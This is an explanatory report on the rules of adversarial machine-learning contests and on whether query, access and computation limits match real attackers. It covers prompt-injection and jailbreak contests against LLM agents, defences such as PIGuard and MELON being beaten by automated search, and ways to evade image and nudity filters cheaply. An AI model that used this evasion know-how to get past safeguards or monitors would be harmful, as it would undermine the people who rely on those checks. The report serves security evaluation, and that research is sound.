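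Zou and colleagues measured how attack success grew with the number of attempts. They selected 4,700 of the contest's successful attacks, covering 44 forbidden behaviours such as revealing another patient's medical records, and replayed them against 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the success rate was close to 100% for most models, and with 100 queries it was close to 100% for nearly all of them.

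This is roughly what independent attempts would produce. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%, and at 60% it is more than 99.9%. The contestants' own attempts succeeded only 3.4% of the time, which would give about a 30% chance after ten. The curve rises faster because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model. Someone with a collection of proven attacks may need only ten queries, but the curve doesn't show how many a newcomer would need.

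Results from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena are further from the independent case. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, spread over 37 behaviours. They succeeded at least once on only 13 of those behaviours. If people had divided their attempts evenly and every attempt had been equally likely to work, each behaviour would have had an 80% chance of at least one success, and the expected total would have been about 30. Part of the gap may come from people concentrating on certain behaviours, but some behaviours were probably much harder to elicit than others. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once on all 37 behaviours.

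Dziemian and colleagues also found that the number of successful attacks on each model rose in a nearly straight line as attempts accumulated. A participant who had found one working attack could vary it and succeed again on the same behaviour, and each of these successes counted. The steady rise therefore doesn't show that participants kept eliciting new behaviours at the same rate.

Random outputs also complicate these contests, because an attack that works once may fail when repeated. The 2018 image contest avoided this problem by requiring deterministic models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If an attack works half of the time, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once rises from 50% with one attempt to 87.5% with three. HackAPrompt's organisers reduced this problem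 by scoring submissions with the models' randomness set as low as possible.

### Many people against one automated search

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with both automated attacks and human contestants. Most of the defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but the new automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

These attacks used different levels of access. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, and succeeded 96% of the time. Another attack on RPO used the target's word probabilities but no gradients. It trained a language model by reinforcement learning and succeeded 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable because words are separate units, so an attacker can't simply use a gradient to change one slightly, as they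 could with a pixel value.

For agents, they mainly used an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attacks. The search used the agent's responses as feedback, along with the filter's confidence score where a filter was present. The table compares the search with a fixed attack template on two models. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model won't follow instructions in it. PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task and checks whether it repeats a suspicious action.

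| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The search could use up to 800 queries per task, but its success usually levelled off after 100 to 200. PIGuard was the strongest defence on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

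Knowing how the MELON defence worked made attacks on it more successful. Against an agent based on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full details of its design.

More than 500 people competed in the human contest for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. The contestants and the search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Together, the contestants succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%.

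This doesn't mean that a typical person beats the search, because Nasr and colleagues counted a human success if anyone managed it. Up to several hundred people had tried each combination, whereas the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The number of entrants therefore matters as much as the limit on each one. If 500 people may each make 50 attempts, a defence faces up to 25,000. Entrants who opened second accounts would raise the total further, and such accounts could also have distorted MLSEC's query counts.

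People's attempts aren't independent. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that together worked on 21 behaviours and nine models. A single good idea can achieve more than thousands of attempts, and a contest with more entrants is more likely to attract someone who finds one.

Human success rates per attempt can also be a misleading measure of a defence. On one task in Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of attempts succeeded against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. A filter that only blocks suspicious text is very unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. People may have solved the undefended version first and reused their prompts on the protected one. The contest also gave more points for shorter attacks, so some people may have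 shortened successful prompts and resubmitted them.

### When anyone can download the model

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 was closer to the white-box image contests. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes its red-teaming track, in which teams tried to elicit specific undesirable behaviours from a model trained to avoid them. Teams had the weights and could query the model on their own machines. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) gives a limit of five submissions a day for the development phase, which restricted how often teams could get official scores but not how often they could query the model.

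The organisers limited computation instead. Each submission had to contain 50 prompts for each of 50 behaviours. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, an account by contestants, puts the cap for the smaller model, which had seven billion parameters, at 48 hours on an A100, an Nvidia GPU. That leaves

48 × 3,600 seconds / 2,500 prompts ≈ 69 seconds per prompt.

This is very little for GCG, the gradient attack. Each step takes about 330 trillion operations on a model of similar size, and an A100 performs at most about 312 trillion a second at the usual precision, so 69 seconds would allow around 70 steps, compared with 500 in a standard run. Teams could save computation by reusing parts of successful prompts, but the organisers also scored how varied the prompts were.

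*TDC 2023 Update*, the organisers' announcement of the test phase, also required red-teaming methods to be fully automated, with no manual attacks. In that phase, teams received a score for each submission but not the model's answers, and only their last submission counted. The contest therefore measured how well an algorithm worked within a fixed computing budget, whereas HackAPrompt and the Gray Swan contests mostly measured human ingenuity.

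OpenAI's 2025 contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b also gave entrants white-box access, because the model's weights are public. The organisers of such a contest can limit submissions, but they can't count entrants' attempts on private copies.

Public weights also weaken the limits in contests that are officially black-box. HackAPrompt, the SaTML contest and LLMail-Inject each included at least one target model that anyone could download. Entrants could therefore practise offline without using official attempts, as SECRET did in MLSEC. The LLMail-Inject organisers also pointed entrants to downloadable versions of some of the defences.

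In the SaTML contest, the weights of Meta's Llama 2 were public, but each defence's added instructions and filters were secret. Attackers often assumed that other teams had built defences like their own, and Debenedetti and colleagues report that they were usually right. A team could therefore use its own defence as a surrogate for its rivals', much as attackers had used public image classifiers in 2017.

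### Repeated contests and finished products

Gray Swan has turned the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena into a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company that has joined one of the contests, lists one round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues had planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, since attacks collected against older models soon become less useful. These changes keep the contest current but make its results hard to compare over time. A lower success rate could come from better models or harder scenarios, while returning participants bring techniques from earlier rounds.

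Gray Swan's newest contest, which Reflection and other AI developers sponsor, is a three-week bug bounty on indirect prompt injection. Attackers target production agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions in a finished product. They therefore face the whole system, including any filters and permission checks the developer has added. Reflection calls the contest the largest and most realistic red-teaming challenge so far.

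## Do these limits match what real attackers face?

In July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most research on defences had studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. They wanted anyone who justifies a set of rules on security grounds to name at least one real system and one plausible attacker that fit those rules. They also wanted the rules to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, how many queries they can send, which inputs they can submit, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

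Gilmer and colleagues mainly objected to a rule in many image contests that the attacker must start with a photograph someone else has picked and change it as little as possible. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the stream past software that recognises the broadcast, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

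The pirate's cropped photograph would have ranked near the bottom of the Adversarial Vision Challenge, because cropping produces a very large L2 distance. MLSEC's malware tracks came closer to what Gilmer and colleagues wanted, because entrants could change a program in any way that kept it working.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, had defended the simplified game a month earlier. To score an attack, organisers must know the right answer for every altered image, and paying people to label each one is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the picture still shows the same thing and the organisers can reuse the original label. The size limit therefore serves to make attacks faster and less expensive to score, and has little to do with whether people notice the change. Goodfellow compares the game to the fruit fly in biology, a simple subject for basic research.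 Defenders kept losing even this game, which made it worth studying, but he stresses that it doesn't model real security.

Goodfellow helped to organise the 2017 contest and co-wrote Gilmer's paper, so the two positions are compatible. The conclusion people draw from a result is what matters. Brendel and colleagues did connect their 2018 rules to security. They withheld scores and gradients partly because systems such as autonomous cars don't reveal them, which is a testable claim about real attackers.

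Contests also assume that every input comes from an attacker. Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet classifier with a defended one that resisted attacks better but made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defended model is the better choice only when adversarial images make up more than about 7.1% of what it receives. So a defence could win a contest and still be a poor choice for a service that receives few attacks.

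### What a real target reveals

Facebook's defences against spam restrict an attacker far more than the 2018 contest did. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth, which most resembles a contest model, examines content for things like nudity. An attacker who wants to send it a thousand queries has to get them past the other three layers, and the first is partly meant to stop many queries in a short time.

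A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer of the defense stopped them. At different times, the same post may lead to a ban, a test of whether the user is human, or no visible reaction. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, by contrast, attackers immediately received a label for each image, and the rules guaranteed that the same image would always get the same label.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating 40 frequently targeted sites, and 9,174 were sent to human analysts because their classification was uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). None of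 these requires computing the detector's gradients, and phishers have used similar methods for decades.

The attackers had little feedback. To learn the detector's verdict, a phisher had to subscribe to the security product, visit their own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. Entrants in MLSEC's phishing track, by contrast, received a detector's exact probability for every page they sent.

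However, the search could easily have missed the most successful attacks. It covered only pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so a page that thoroughly fooled the detector would never have reached the analysts. An MLSEC entry scored a point only if the phishing probability fell below 0.1, and a real attack of that quality might well have gone unseen. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that nobody can prove how an attacker produced a given page without asking the attacker.

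Incident reports are weak evidence for a similar reason, since people can report only the attacks they notice and recognise. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues got two results when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Much the same is true of software that detects intruders in computer networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such a detector. It adds that outsiders normally can't query these detectors, and that the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no access to the detector or knowledge of it.

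But attackers who don't use gradients may still have a copy of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep the best one, without computing a gradient. Anyone with a private copy of a detector could run this search as often as they liked.

Private copies are fairly easy to get. In a 2021 survey cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of mobile apps with machine-learning models left them unprotected. The source code of OpenPilot, an automated driving system, is public, as are the weights of language models such as gpt-oss-20b. White-box rules are realistic for these targets, whatever method the attacker chooses.

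Attackers can get scores mainly from services that sell predictions. Google's image-recognition service returned confidence scores with its labels when researchers attacked it in 2018 and 2019. A commercial nudity detector rated images from 1 to 5 when researchers attacked it in 2023, but those researchers doubted that any system guarding a platform would return scores. An attacker's access therefore depends a good deal on whether they are a paying customer of the model or someone it is meant to stop.

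### A thousand queries in 33 seconds

A thousand queries is a small number for a paying customer. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the 2018 budget of 1,000 queries per photograph takes about 33 seconds, and the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack averaged on ResNet-50 take about 11 hours. HopSkipJump can make good use of such a limit because it sends most of its queries in batches. The Boundary Attack is slower because each step depends on earlier answers.

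Two teams showed that this service could be fooled within roughly the contest's budget. Brunner and colleagues used their Biased Boundary Attack to make the service label a photograph of a person as a "bear", which took 346 queries. They counted the attack as successful if the top label contained that word and words such as "face" and "person" had disappeared from the list. Preventing the service from detecting the pedestrians in a street scene took exactly 1,000 queries. The changes were visible, but the team thought they were small enough to fool an unsuspecting person.

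Liu and colleagues got the service to label a flag as "sky" after 500 queries and a dog-like animal as "hair" after 1,500. The changes were typically only about 0.4 and 2.2 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. Neither team's attack used the confidence scores that the service returned.

These demonstrations used only a handful of pictures, so they give no success rate. They suggest that the 1,000-query cap was about right for a commercial image classifier of the time. But a customer who pays to have a photograph labelled usually gains nothing from a wrong label. The attacks that matter are on models used to protect something, where what an attacker loses by making a query depends on the model's answer.

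### Paying more for a query that gets caught

Suppose someone wants to post a nude picture on a social network that filters nudity. Uploading a harmless photograph costs them almost nothing, but each upload that the filter catches brings them closer to losing their account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the model puts it in the class that the attacker is trying to escape. They measure the cost of an attack as

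cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the total number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that are flagged, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one. A contest cap treats c_flagged as zero.

Label-only attacks do badly by this measure because they work right at the decision boundary, where about half of all small steps end on the wrong side. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested these attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the original label as the forbidden class, the classifier flagged 50% to 84% of each attack's queries.

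Their remedy changes how an attack measures the distance to the boundary. If 1,000 small steps separate an image that passes the filter from the original, which doesn't, binary search finds the boundary in about ten queries, of which about five get flagged. An attacker can instead start from the image that passes and move one step at a time until a query is flagged. This takes up to 1,000 queries but only one flag. It is the same problem as finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only one egg, where a flagged query is a broken egg. With two eggs and 1,000 floors, you can go up about 32 floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then search the last stretch floor by floor with the second, which takes at most about 63 drops in total.

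The method helps attacks that spend most of their queries measuring distances, such as Opt Attack, but it can't help the Boundary Attack, which only checks whether particular images pass. The table gives the median number of queries to reach an L2 distance of 10, a typical change of about 7 per pixel value. The figures for the stealthy versions combine the published counts with the published ratios. The last two columns show the results of the cost formula, with the cost of one flag as the unit.

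| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 times as much as a query | Cost if a flag costs 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt Attack | 9,731 | 4,975 | 4,985 | 4,976 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 3,848 | 3,843 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 955 | 953 |
| Opt Attack, stealthy | About 1.7 million | 686 | About 2,400 | About 850 |
| HopSkipJump, stealthy | About 1.1 million | About 610 | About 1,700 | About 720 |

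Counting only flagged queries does not change the ranking of the three original attacks. Opt Attack is still the least efficient of them, but its stealthy version needs fewer flagged queries than ordinary HopSkipJump. Whether that helps a real attacker depends on how much a flagged query costs. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query, and at the lower end of that range ordinary HopSkipJump is still the cheapest attack.

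*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the stealthy attacks ignore the cost of unflagged queries. The cost formula includes this cost, but Debenedetti and colleagues designed their attacks as if it were zero. Unflagged queries still count toward upload limits. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day in 2023, so the 1.1 million queries of stealthy HopSkipJump would have taken one account more than 15 months.

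Making more queries to get fewer flagged works much better when the rules limit the largest change to any pixel value. To get within a limit of 8 out of 255, the ordinary RayS attack needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. The stealthy version needed about 390, of which 103 were flagged, and would cost less than half as much at either price.

### Getting a new account

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on the commercial nudity detector, using 200 images. The ordinary version took 225 queries to reach a typical result, of which 172 were flagged, and the stealthy version took 311, of which 79 were flagged. Both had to change pixel values by a noticeable amount, up to 32 out of 255. One reason the changes were so large is that the service accepted only ordinary image files, which store pixel values as whole numbers, while the attack normally relies on much finer steps.

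Under Facebook's published policy at the time, a user could not post for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. An attacker who abandoned each account at the seventh violation would need 12 accounts for the stealthy attack and 25 for the ordinary one. Attackers can buy ready-made accounts, so a ban makes an attack more expensive but doesn't end it. If an account cost $5, one picture would cost $60 or $125. That would be far too expensive for a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per picture, but it might not stop someone who wants to humiliate a particular person with a single image.

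By the same arithmetic, the 2018 cap of 1,000 queries was generous. If a filter flagged 54% to 84% of those queries, as the ImageNet classifier did with HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, the attacker would collect 540 to 840 violations and use up 78 to 120 accounts on each photograph.

Even these numbers may overstate what a real attacker can do. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. The calculation also treats the accounts as unconnected, although Facebook looks for fake accounts and a stateful defence such as Blacklight compares queries across accounts. A dozen new accounts uploading near-identical nude pictures would be easy to link.

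An attacker can avoid most of this. A transfer attack needs no test queries, and Petuum-CMU's published algorithm needs only three. An attacker can also practise elsewhere. The company that sells the nudity detector expects customers to send it nude pictures and charges the same for every query. If a social network used that detector, an attacker could buy access, make thousands of queries as an ordinary customer and upload only the final picture to the network.

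The 2018 contest scored attacks by a median, so an attack had to work on most of the photographs. Goodfellow notes that a real attacker can instead look for a single input that causes a mistake and send it repeatedly. A model with an excellent median score may still be very easy to fool on a few photographs, and an attacker who can choose the starting picture will choose one of those.

### Computation, labour and the age of a limit

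Real attackers have no 90-second limit on how long their programs can run. The closest equivalent is a live deadline. Someone pirating a boxing match has to alter the picture during the broadcast, which at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, although the same crop can be used for every frame. Most other attackers can let a program run overnight.

Computation may not be their main expense either. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that optimising an adversarial example is cheap and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that using more computation in a gradient attack, by testing more candidate changes at each step, soon brought diminishing returns.

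Labour is harder to count than queries, and contests mostly ignore it. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission times for MLSEC's 2021 phishing track. The two-person winning team sent its last submission on day 42, the final day, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, had finished by day 12. The winners therefore used at most 84 person-days and 320 queries, and the third-placed entrant used 12 person-days and 608 queries. The gap in effort was probably smaller than this, because the winners passed some of that time waiting to see what their rivals would do. Still, a criminal with phishing pages to put online would be unlikely to work an extra month to save 288 queries.

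Research papers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences and found only three that gave a cost in money. None counted the work people put in.

Any fixed limit also becomes less realistic with time, and a query cap does so because attacks improve. The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. By 2023, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, later methods had cut that by a factor of 10 to 1,000. With attacks such as ADBA available, a contest that kept the 2018 cap of 1,000 queries would test defences against a much stronger attacker than its organisers had in mind.

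A limit in seconds loosens whenever hardware gets faster, unless the organisers keep running the old machines. A limit on forward and backward passes doesn't have this problem, but the passes get cheaper. Suppose an attacker can afford 100 passes per image today and the price of a pass halves every year. After three years the same money buys 800 passes, so a contest that still allows 100 represents an attacker with an eighth of the budget. If the price fell by a factor of ten each year, the attacker could afford 100,000 passes. Organisers therefore have to revise the limit for every edition if they want it to represent a fixed amount of money, but they have to keep it unchanged if they want to compare results between years.

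The table matches the main limits with the people they describe best and worst.

| Limit | Closest real attacker | Real attacker with more power than the rules allow | Real attacker with less power than the rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the weights | Someone who copies an unprotected model from a phone app | Someone who can bypass the model, for example by knocking over a stop sign | A spammer who can't tell which layer of a filter blocked a post |
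| Labels only | A user who sees at once whether a filter has blocked an upload | A customer of a service that returns scores | A phisher who has to wait for a page to appear on a blocklist |
| 1,000 queries per image, with no penalty for getting caught | A customer of an image-recognition service with a small budget | A customer who can send 1,800 queries a minute for hours | Someone whose account is restricted after seven violations |
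| Seconds of computation per image | A spammer who alters pictures in bulk on rented hardware | Someone who needs one picture and can wait for days | A pirate who has to alter a live broadcast frame by frame |
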